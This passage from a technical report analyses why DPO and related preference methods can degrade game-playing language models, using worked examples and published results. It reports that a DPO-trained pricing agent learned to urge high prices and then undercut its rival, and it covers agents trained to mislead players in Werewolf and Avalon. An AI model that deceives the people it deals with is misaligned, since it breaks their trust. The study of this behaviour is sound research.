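DPO moves too far in the right direction. In the earlier example, labels that were right 60% of the time came from a difference of only 10 percentage points in win rate. If that difference were the reward, the penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of A by only $e^{0.1/0.1} \approx 2.7$, whereas DPO multiplies them by 58.

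This argument applies only when errors are random, not when most labels favour the worse move, as in the earlier raid example.

### Random errors with one label per position

When each position has only one label, $q$ is either 1 or 0, and the formula gives an infinite shift. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing can happen with several labels. If people prefer one action 80% of the time, three labels all favour it with probability 51%. When they do, DPO's best policy never chooses the other action, whatever the value of $\beta$.

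At the start of DPO training, a wrong label pushes the policy as hard as a right one. Later it pushes harder, because DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label. Once the policy predicts the better move with probability 0.9, a wrong label has nine times the weight of a right one. This weighting stops the policy at the correct log-odds when a position has many labels, but when a position's only label is wrong, only what the network has learned from similar positions counteracts it.

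In the extreme case, the network memorises every label. If 60% are right, it then plays the better move in 60% of those positions.

| Starting probability of the better move | After DPO with unlimited labels per position | After memorising one label per position |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 60% |

So noisy labels can make an agent worse when data are scarce and the agent's choices are already more accurate than the labels. A real network shares what it learns between positions, so its result would probably fall between the last two columns.

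Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that fitting a separate reward model reduces the problem. When all the labels agree, the best-fitting difference in reward would also be infinite, but developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps the difference finite. If the fitted difference is 0.2, the penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$ changes the odds 7.4-fold. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't fit a separate reward model.

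Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, measured the effect of heavy label noise. They trained a small language model to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment classifier. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. DPO's average score fell from 0.99 with clean labels to 0.88. PPO with a reward model trained on the same noisy labels fell further, from 0.99 to 0.78. The noise caused a moderate drop, far smaller than DPO's collapse in Diplomacy, although errors probably average out more easily with film reviews, which resemble one another more than Diplomacy positions do.

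### Correct labels with unequal stakes

An agent can also get worse when every label is right. Suppose the policy can't distinguish two kinds of position. In four out of five positions, an aggressive order raises the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and in the fifth it lowers the chance by 30 points. Aggressive orders therefore lower the chance of winning by 4.4 points on average, but 80% of the labels correctly favour them. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the odds of an aggressive order by about a million.

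According to Liu and colleagues, a key limitation of DPO is that it cannot account for how much better one option is than the other. One method they describe, Preference Ranking Optimization, scales the gap between two answers' probabilities according to the difference in their rewards. Like the offset described earlier, it requires numerical rewards and not just labels.

Labels computed from rewards are especially prone to this problem, because a program will label even a pair with values of 0.501 and 0.500.

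### Probability that leaves the pair

DPO controls the ratio between the two options in a pair, but not their total probability. In their 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO, Xu and colleagues, a different group from the DipLLM team, illustrate this with three actions. The reference policy chooses each of the first two half the time and never chooses the third. The data contain one pair, in which the first action beats the second. If the trained policy gives these actions probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is

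$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The third action does not appear. In the standoff, the first action is Red's supported attack, which wins 80% of games. The second is the lone attack, which wins 20%, and the third is a retreat that always loses. With $\beta = 0.1$, several possible policies compare as follows.

| Supported attack | Lone attack | Retreat | DPO loss | Games won |
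|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.589 | 74% |
| 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.589 | 7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 8% |

The last policy has the lowest possible loss but wins 8% of games, even though the single label is correct. PPO with a penalty for leaving the reference policy could not reach the last policy, because the reference gives retreating zero probability and any probability of retreating would make the penalty infinite.

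Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO finds by optimising a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but the example shows that other policies can minimise it too. The proof establishes which solutions are possible, not how often training reaches a bad one. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's explicit penalty kept their probabilities low.

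In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain why real networks move probability to answers outside the preference pair. They call it "likelihood displacement" when the preferred answer becomes less likely even as DPO's loss falls.

A language model represents the situation as a list of numbers and scores each possible next word by how well the word's own list matches that representation. To favour one word over another, training shifts the representation in the direction that separates the two words. If the words are similar, that direction may match the preferred word only weakly and may match an unrelated or opposite word better.

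A simplified example uses one number for aggression: 2 for a reckless attack, 1 for a careful attack and −1 for a retreat. A label prefers the careful attack to the reckless one, so training shifts the representation towards less aggression. With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives:

| | Reckless attack | Careful attack | Retreat | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.693 |
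| After a shift of 1 | 8% | 41% | 51% | 0.644 |
| After a shift of 2 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 0.598 |

The careful attack gains on the reckless one at every stage, as the label requires, but the agent ends up retreating.

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers, so conflicts between examples can't explain the result. When they trained one model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

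They also trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had written. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, one eight-billion-parameter model refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%. The pairs came from the model's current answers, so fresh data does not always prevent the problem. Human-labelled pairs written by a variety of other models caused no displacement.

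The drop depended most on how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations prevented it. Counting how many characters differed between the answers did not identify the harmful pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025), a later study, reports that displacement also occurs on test data, where the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell.

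Diplomacy may be especially vulnerable to displacement because two plans for ten units can differ in a single order, and one unit's possible orders use many of the same words. Noisy labels could increase displacement, since the theory in *Unintentional Unalignment* predicts more of it when an answer is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. Noise could therefore damage an agent indirectly, even though random errors alone would only pull it back towards the reference.

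### Data from other players

If DPO's preference pairs came from the DipNet games behind DipLLM's training data, many pairs compared orders that the language model would rarely choose before fine-tuning. DPO could learn to rank two rare orders correctly without improving the orders the agent actually gives.

In a close parallel from 2024, Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming contest problems, where tests show whether a program works. DPO used pairs of correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset, while PPO rewarded the model when its own programs passed the tests. For each new problem, the model wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten.

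| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, the starting point | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | 0.0% |
| DPO repeated on the model's own programs | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the DPO model was writing many meaningless fragments of code. The labels were almost perfect because they came from tests, so label noise is unlikely to explain this. This is the strongest evidence that DPO can destroy an ability the model already had even without noisy labels, although writing a program, unlike playing a strategic game, involves no opponent.

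Using the model's own programs helped only a little. On a second set of programming problems, repeated DPO also left models of all three sizes worse than they started. With the largest model, the share of introductory problems solved in five attempts fell from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. However, the data were not entirely the model's own, because the researchers used a program from the dataset as the preferred answer when the model wrote no correct one.

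Fresh data made a much larger difference in a test of safe conversation. A model trained with DPO on existing pairs gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and two rounds of DPO on new answers raised it to 99.7%. PPO reached 99.5%, and a separate evaluation model rated its answers far more helpful.

Poorly configured PPO could also make a model worse. With small batches and no scaling of advantages, it reduced the share of introductory programming problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Scaling the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference policy raised the share to the 44.4% reported above. A poor score from one untuned run is therefore weak evidence against a method.

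These comparisons date from 2024 and used older models. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) finds that, in theory, neither DPO nor reinforcement learning with a learned reward model is always better. Which one does better depends on whether the reward model or the policy is less able to represent the right solution. If both have the same limitations, DPO with fresh data can beat both ordinary DPO and the reward-model method. The paper also gives an example with limited data in which the reward-model method needs significantly fewer samples than DPO. None of this work covers PPO trained directly on game results.

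### Corrected losses

Researchers have changed the DPO loss in several ways, and each change addresses a different cause of failure.

**Correcting for noise.** Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each label is wrong with a known probability $\varepsilon$. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss for the reversed one. Their robust loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1 - 2\varepsilon}.$$

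With 40% noise, this loss is $3\mathcal{L} - 2\mathcal{L}'$. Its average over right and wrong labels equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. In the film-review test, it raised the score from 0.88 back to 0.99. The theory suggests it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO with clean labels, or 25 times as much with 40% noise.

In a game, this correction could backfire. A clean label would always favour the better move, so the corrected loss has no finite minimum, even with unlimited data. Without the correction, training would stop at a 58-fold change in odds. The correction also makes every label, including the wrong ones, have a stronger effect at the start of training, five times as strong with 40% noise.

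An older version, conservative DPO, uses the loss $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$, where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the loss with the preference label flipped. Training then has a stopping point even with a single label, again at a 58-fold change if $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Conservative DPO scored only 0.83 in the film-review test.

More recent methods don't treat all labels alike. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is wrong. A pair with an error probability of 0.5 has no effect on training, and a higher probability can reverse the direction of the update. This might suit games, where a label from one game is almost random when the two options differ only slightly in value. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses a limited number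 of labels, and trims the loss to reduce the influence of those labels. Its guarantees cover only log-linear policies, which are much simpler than full language models.

**Setting a limit.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues use, it is

$$\left(\beta h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

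A single label now has a target of $h = 1/(2\beta)$, or a 148-fold change in odds when $\beta = 0.1$. If there are many labels and 60% favour A, the best shift is $h = 1$, or 2.7-fold, the same change that the win-rate reward would give in the earlier example. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the target as regularisation that DPO lacks.

But IPO controls only the ratio within each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that its best policy is therefore usually not unique, so Red's retreat remains a problem. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too. In the noisy film-review test, IPO scored 0.82, below DPO. IPO's reward also depends on which options are paired. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the reward for an option as that option's chance of beating another drawn from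 the policy that supplies the comparisons. A mediocre plan can therefore earn a high reward if the data mostly pair it with bad ones.

Another remedy adds an imitation term, $-\lambda \log \pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)$, to the loss to penalise a low probability for the preferred option. Two early methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues use a similar term for a good or top-ranked answer. In the three-action example, the term removes the tie between the policy that retreats 90% of the time and the one that always chooses the supported attack. With $\lambda = 1$, the first has a loss of 2.3 and the second has a loss of zero.

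In the refusal experiment, adding an imitation term prevented the drop, but removing pairs with similar responses raised refusal rates more. Imitation also does harm when labels are wrong or both options are bad, because it still makes the recorded choice more likely. DipLLM's loss is a weighted form of imitation, which may be one reason it avoided DPO's collapse.

### Which causes fit the Diplomacy score?

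The following ranking is an inference, because the DipLLM paper does not report enough to test it. It assumes that DPO started from the unit-by-unit model. If DPO started from a different model, it may not have made the agent worse.

1. **Probability moving outside the pairs** fits best. It can turn a working model into one that produces almost nothing useful, as in the programming contests, and it requires no wrong labels. It could also explain why the agent survived in 38% of games but won fewer than 1%. In Diplomacy, a unit without an order holds its position. If DPO made the model write invalid orders and the program ignored them, the agent would mostly have stood still.
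2. **Pairs from DipNet's games** probably contributed if DPO used them, because they would have left the agent's own likely orders out of the comparison. The refusal experiment shows that pairs from other models are not always harmful, so this is a less convincing explanation by itself.
3. **Small differences in value** could have taught harmful habits through correct labels. This would more naturally produce a mediocre agent than one that loses all its territory in 61% of games.
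4. **Random label noise alone** fits worst. With plenty of similar positions, it would leave the agent close to its starting point or better. With few, it could do damage, but an agent that scores 9.9% has less good judgement to lose than a strong one.

A high learning rate or too many passes through the data could have made any of these worse.

The most useful measurement would be the probability of the preferred order, the rejected order and everything else, before and after DPO. This would take little computation because DipLLM's prompts list the candidate orders for each unit (six in one example). If the preferred order became less likely even in the training positions, while other orders or invalid text became more likely, displacement would be the most likely cause. If the preferred order became more likely but the agent still played worse, the problem would be the labels or the choice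 of pairs. Researchers could then relabel the same pairs using averages over many replays and retrain. If the score recovered, that would suggest the original labels were noisy. If it stayed low, they could keep the more accurate labels and remove pairs with nearly equal values, then repeat the training with pairs drawn from the agent's own orders.

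## Are game results a cleaner signal than labels?

A game program rarely gets the winner wrong, so an outcome reward is almost always correct. By comparison, 5% to 10% of people's labels for short Atari clips were wrong. But a correct reward can contain very little information about a particular move, because the result reflects every decision in the game, including the opponents'. Suppose move A's win rate is either 50% or 60%, and both are equally likely at first. One win with A raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to only about 55%.

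### How many games does it take to judge a move?

A common statistical standard for comparing two win rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, allows a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of games needed with each move is then about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

| Win rates of the two moves | Games needed with each move |
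|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |

The first row describes Red's two plans in the standoff against the predictable Blue, where a single choice largely decides the game. Most moves in a long game probably belong nearer the bottom of the table.

A less accurate signal can be more informative if it concerns the move itself. If a judge compares two moves directly and is right 90% of the time, the majority of three independent judgements is right 97% of the time. Counting wins takes about 180 games with each move to reach the same accuracy when one move wins 60% of the time and the other 50%. However, judges may share a misconception about strategy that more labels would not correct, whereas luck averages out over more games.

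### Why can noisy results still train an agent?

PPO doesn't need to reach a verdict on any single move. In its simplest form, before clipping, the update is the average over many games of

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $R$ is the final result, $b$ is a baseline, and the gradient is the direction that makes the recorded action more probable. A baseline that is the same for every action does not change the average update, because

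$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The baseline reduces the noise. If a policy plays the move that wins 60% of games and the move that wins 50% equally often, the average update to the log-odds of the better move is +0.025 per game, whatever the baseline. The standard deviation is 0.37 with no baseline and 0.25 with a baseline of 0.55, the average result, so the baseline cuts the number of games needed for the same precision by more than half. Even with the baseline, a batch of 10 games favours the worse move 37% of the time, a batch of 100 games 16% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 games less than 0.1% of the time.

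A value function can reduce the noise much further, because training can use its estimate of the next position instead of waiting for the final result. If the estimates are accurate and an opponent's reply typically shifts the position's value by five percentage points, then by the same formula, about four positions after each move are enough to tell the 60% move from the 50% move. But if the value function is biased and overrates the positions after the worse move by more than ten points, training on its estimates alone will favour that move however many games the agent plays. The value function must also learn from the same noisy results, although each finished game provides a training example for every position in it.

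GRPO's group average also reduces the noise. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to teams of language models that write text and code together, and noted that estimates from a single attempt have high variance (*LLM Collaboration With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). For an agent that wins about half its games, an average over 16 attempts is typically off by about 12 percentage points, and an average over 64 by about 6. But if the only reward comes at the end, every turn in an attempt receives the same advantage. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models through self-play, therefore adds rewards for individual turns.

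*MARSHAL* also calculates advantages separately for each role. In a game where the first player wins 70% of the time, the average result over both roles is 0.5. With that average as the baseline, the first player's moves have an average advantage of +0.2 and the second player's −0.2, even if both play perfectly. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the resulting updates as biased, but by the algebra above, the shared baseline adds noise without changing the average update. Separate baselines of 0.7 and 0.3 reduce the average squared advantage by 16%. If the first player wins 90% of the time, separate baselines reduce it by 64%.

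### What happened in games with hidden roles?

In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, players have secret roles, and one side tries to mislead the other through discussion and votes. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to control one player in each of six such games. The player received a reward of 1 if its side achieved its objective and 0 otherwise, and its role varied from game to game.

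| Game | Average reward during training |
|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | about 0.61 overall, ending near 0.63 |
| Avalon | rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but only 0.25 overall |
| Werewolf | peaked near 0.88, ended near 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | about 0.52 overall, ending close to where it started |
| Spyfall | about 0.40 overall, ending near 0.50 |
| Deception | peaked near 0.75, ended near 0.50 |

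Zhang and colleagues consider Secret Hitler the clearest success, but the agent's final reward in that game was barely above its average over training, so it may have improved little. The other players were fixed language models, so changing opponents can't explain the instability. Noisy results and poor credit assignment are more likely causes.

An experiment with fixed roles in Avalon supports this explanation. Good players try to complete missions, and one of them, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side completes its missions, the evil Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin. Four roles received the same reward for winning, but only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its messages became shorter, and it often just agreed with others until the final guess. Much of its result depended on that guess, as in the first row of the earlier table, so the result contained much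 more information about it.

Zhang and colleagues also directly rewarded a narrower skill, which was guessing each player's team accurately after reading part of an Avalon game. One seven-billion-parameter model improved from about 0.55 to 0.78, and three other models gained 6 to 11 percentage points. The seven-billion-parameter model also made better use of accumulating evidence. Before training, its accuracy fell from about 0.58 at the first mission to 0.48 at the second, but after training it rose from 0.71 to 0.85. These gains in accuracy are not directly comparable with the results in the table, which measure wins. The task was also easier to learn from, because the program had a record of the hidden teams and could score each guess immediately.

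The next experiment tested whether such skills help win whole games. One policy controlled every player on one side. It received rewards for correct beliefs about roles, for swaying other players' votes, and for intermediate events such as exiling a werewolf, but not for winning. It received penalties for invalid output and for revealing secret information.

| Game | Win rate at the start | Win rate at the end |
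|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, six players | about 25% | nearly 100% |
| Werewolf, nine players | about 10% | 95–100% |
| Avalon | near 0% | 65–75% |

In nine-player Werewolf, the trained good side also won between 72% and 96% of its 100 games against each of nine models. This is strong evidence that shaped rewards can teach an agent to beat fixed opponents, but weaker evidence of how much worse a reward for winning would have done, because the earlier experiments trained one player in varying roles, not a whole side. Zhang and colleagues say only that winning gave a sparse and unstable signal in preliminary runs. Prompting one model to state its beliefs and plan how to influence others also raised its Werewolf win rate from 24% to 37% before any training.

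Evaluators who did not know which policy they were judging then rated complete games on a scale of 1 to 5. Training raised the average overall rating from 1.43 to 2.52 and the rating for strategic correctness from 1.21 to 2.38. The rating for human-like play rose from 1.64 to 2.00, but the difference was not statistically significant in matched games. The trained agents still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

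The paper attributes all 178 ratings to invited people. However, one check excludes games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that model overlaps with the "scalable evaluator". This suggests that a language model supplied 148 of the ratings, those for the 74 matched pairs of games. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what people think of the trained agents.

These experiments compared one numerical reward with another and used no preference pairs. The better reward used hidden information that a person watching the game might not have. MaKTO, a Werewolf training method, addresses the separate question of whether labels for single steps work better than labels for whole games.

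### When have wins and losses been enough?

Results alone worked better in a set of much smaller games. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models through self-play on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a simplified form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The training algorithm was REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO without clipping. Each role $p$ in each game $G$ had its own running baseline:

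$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

The researchers tested the models on eight benchmarks, mainly in mathematics and science, to see whether playing games improves reasoning in general. They also trained models to imitate 25,000 recordings of expert play.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
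| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play beat imitation with every model, but the gains were only one to two points for the two models that had already learned to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. The game results follow a similar pattern. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smallest base model's average win rate rose from 18.7% before training to 59.5% afterwards. An instruction-tuned model without this training averaged 57.6%. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to follow rules and produce valid answers, not from better strategy.

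Separate baselines for each role were essential. Without them, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within 100 to 200 training steps, and its benchmark average fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at about 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the average rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates. The final reward also did not directly encourage written reasoning.

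The choice of opponent affected how much the model could learn from each result. When it trained against a fixed Gemini model, it won no games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. An agent that always loses receives identical rewards, so it can't tell its better moves from its worse ones. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier, which kept both wins and losses in the data. Self-play also produced larger gains on the benchmarks.

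These games may suit outcome rewards unusually well. Tic-Tac-Toe lasts at most nine moves, and each game has only two players with opposite interests. An Avalon player's result depends on many more messages and votes, including those of teammates. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' findings, although the two experiments also used different algorithms and measured different things.

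Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, object that final results reward any habit that wins, including ones that are useless elsewhere. A poker agent that learns "King beats Queen" earns as much as one that works through the cases and compares expected values. Their method changes SPIRAL's advantage to

$$A_{\text{mod}} = \varphi A_{\text{game}} + 0.2\,\psi.$$

GPT-4, another language model, reads the agent's reasoning and assigns both scores. The first, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts during the game. If an agent loses but its reasoning is entirely game-specific and develops well, $\varphi = 0$ and $\psi = 1$, so its advantage is still +0.2. The method therefore trains agents for a style of reasoning as well as for winning.

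In Feng and colleagues' tests, the new method scored 60% on one mathematics competition, compared with 45% for SPIRAL and 50% for the untrained model. But SPIRAL's paper reports 61.6% on the same competition with the same starting model. On the eight benchmarks that both papers use, SPIRAL's published scores are higher than the new method's on six, equal on one and slightly lower on one. Feng and colleagues' SPIRAL run may have been unusually weak, although test conditions differed between the papers and they ran both methods under the same settings. The new method also won more often in three unfamiliar games, but each game had only ten matches, so its 20-point lead in two of the games amounts to about two extra wins in each.

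The objection matters most when training is meant to improve reasoning outside the game. For an agent meant to win at Diplomacy, knowledge specific to Diplomacy is useful. A habit that works only against the current opponents is a more serious problem, because those opponents may change.

### What changes when the opponents also learn?

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that an agent can treat the other players as part of its environment only while their policies stay fixed. If they are also learning, the reward for the same action changes during training.

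The standoff shows how this can prevent learning from settling, even without noise. Red initially chooses the supported attack 60% of the time, and Blue initially stays in the port half the time. In each update, both sides calculate the exact win rates of their two plans against the other's current policy. Each then raises the probability of its better plan by a tenth of the difference between those win rates.

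| Update | Red chooses the supported attack | Blue stays in the port |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | 50% | 38% |
| 16 | 36% | 50% |
| 24 | 50% | 66% |
| 32 | 69% | 49% |

Blue responds to Red's supported attacks by raiding more often. This makes the lone attack better for Red, which makes staying better for Blue. After a full cycle, Red is further from the 50% equilibrium than at the start. An opponent who knew Red's final policy could win 69% of games by always raiding, up from 60% at the beginning. But as with the circle of plans described earlier, the average over the whole cycle is close to equilibrium, with both sides' probabilities within two points of 50%.

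When opponents keep learning, old information also becomes misleading. PPO discards its old games, but its value function still takes time to adjust to the opponents' new strategies, and the labels in a fixed set of preference pairs may reflect strategies the opponents no longer use.

Win rates in self-play are a poor measure of progress. An agent that wins 51% of games against its recent self may be improving slowly, standing still or cycling through the same strategies. Researchers can instead measure exploitability. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is half the Nash gap, where the gap is the total the players could gain by each changing only its own policy. In the standoff, exploitability rises from 0.05 to 0.10 over the 32 updates.

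### Does PPO reach an equilibrium?

Standard PPO is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in general. Clipping makes each policy change smaller, but the policies can still cycle. Garrido-Merchán also describes theorems about a broad class of learning rules in which each player adjusts without knowing the others' rewards. No rule in this class reaches an equilibrium in every game.

A pull towards a reference policy can stop the cycling. If both sides in the standoff also move 5% of the way back towards an even mixture at each update, Red ends about 4 percentage points from equilibrium after 32 updates, instead of 19. This works so well because the even mixture is the equilibrium here, which isn't true of most games.

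*NashDreamer* (2026) compares two methods that handle this differently. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy, and its theoretical version provably reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Magnetic Mirror Descent keeps the reference fixed and is guaranteed to reach only an approximate equilibrium, which an opponent can still exploit to some degree. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as the reference and proves convergence when training starts close enough to the equilibrium. With conventional settings, none of the 40 training runs using the running average collapsed, compared with 10 of 40 using a periodically replaced reference. Over the full range of settings, the difference was not statistically significant.

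PPO can nevertheless work well without a proof. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran more than 7,000 training runs on five two-player zero-sum games, including Liar's Dice and versions of Tic-Tac-Toe with hidden moves. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game and measured exploitability exactly. PPO and two similar methods performed about equally well, and the four more specialised algorithms did not beat them. The tests rewarded random play more strongly than is usual in single-agent problems, which pulls play towards an even mixture. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games were fairly similar and that other versions of the specialised algorithms might do better.

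An even mixture of actions is a poor reference when most actions are bad. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) tested a form of rock-paper-scissors in which players first had to walk to the right square on a grid or forfeit. PPO with a gradually weakening pull towards random play learned almost nothing for the first seven million steps. PPO with a pull towards a running average of its own network weights came close to equilibrium within two million. The average gradually dropped moves that led to forfeits but kept the useful plans from earlier in the cycle. Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale, because very few of a player's possible joint actions make sense.

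These guarantees and tests concern two players with opposite interests. *NePPO* (2026) examines a wider range of games, from shared interests to full conflict. When each player trained separately with PPO, the policies sometimes cycled. Another common method, MAPPO, trained all players to maximise their combined reward. Its players could still gain much by deviating, and under full conflict it barely learned because the combined reward was always zero. The same would happen in Diplomacy if all seven players trained on the sum of their sum-of-squares scores, which is always 100%.

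## When has preference training worked in strategic games?

DPO collapsed in Diplomacy and in programming contests under particular data and settings. In 2025 and early 2026, three research teams used preference labels to train language models for strategic games, and all three reported stronger players. Each team's way of choosing labels avoids some of the problems described so far.

### Replaying a conversation from one point

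*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on games in which two players talk before or while they act. At one of the model's turns, the program copied the conversation into eight branches. The model wrote a separate reply in each branch, and every branch then continued to the end of the game. The final reward in each branch became the score of the model's first reply there.

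DPO and GRPO both learned from these branches. For DPO, the program paired any two replies with different rewards, giving up to 28 pairs per group. Both replies in a pair start from the same position, as DPO's derivation requires, and both come from the current policy. The labels still depend partly on luck, because the program plays out each reply only once. GRPO compared each reply's reward with the group's average. A third method, STaR, imitated every turn of the most successful conversations.

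The first of the three games is rock-paper-scissors with a conversation beforehand. In the second, two firms set prices for the same product over five rounds, and the firm with the lower price makes all the sales in that round. If both firms charge the price a monopolist would choose, each earns half the maximum profit, which is a normalised score of 0.5. In the third game, a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity and a price, and a score of 0.5 means they have equal bargaining power.

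| Training | Rock-paper-scissors, games won | Price competition, normalised earnings | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| STaR | 51.1% | −0.05 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 73.4% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.44 | 0.82 |

In the price competition, the DPO agent learned to argue for high prices and then undercut its rival. In one sample round, each unit cost $70 to make. The agent called $130 a safe bet but charged $110, while its opponent charged $150. This earned the agent 57% of the maximum profit for the round, more than the half it would have earned by cooperating honestly.

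Conchello Vendrell and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it compares replies directly, whereas GRPO first reduces each reply to a single score. This explanation is not very convincing, since GRPO also computes that score by comparing the reply with the others. Differences in tuning could explain part of the gap. Both methods used a $\beta$ of 0.1, although $\beta$ has a different role in each loss. In a preliminary test of GRPO, on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent could not play paper, lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 raised the win rate from 42% to 58%. The agent did so by always playing scissors, so its strategy had hardly improved, but the original $\beta$ was clearly limiting its reward.

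The labels also reflected two shaped rewards, which all three methods used alongside game results. The smaller one rewarded natural-sounding replies. The larger one rewarded "leverage opportunity", the best average reward the agent could earn against the opponent's current move probabilities. A win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 2 and a draw 1. If the conversation leads the opponent to play rock 60% of the time and each other move 20% of the time, the agent can earn $0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.4$ by playing paper. Against an opponent who mixes the moves evenly, it can earn only 1. A reply could therefore earn the better label by making the opponent more predictable, even if the agent then lost. In the version without paper, GRPO raised the win rate from 17% to 42% with the game's own reward, and to 56% with the leverage reward added.

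This is good evidence that DPO can train a strategic agent, but weak evidence that it is better than GRPO. The opponent was a fixed copy of the same small model, and the agent always spoke second and bargained as the buyer. The paper gives no error bars, and the difference in rock-paper-scissors is small enough to be due to chance. DPO's lead in bargaining also depends on the measure. GRPO scored higher, 2.10 to 1.15, on a measure that compares the agent's profit with its opponent's.

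### Labels for single actions in Werewolf

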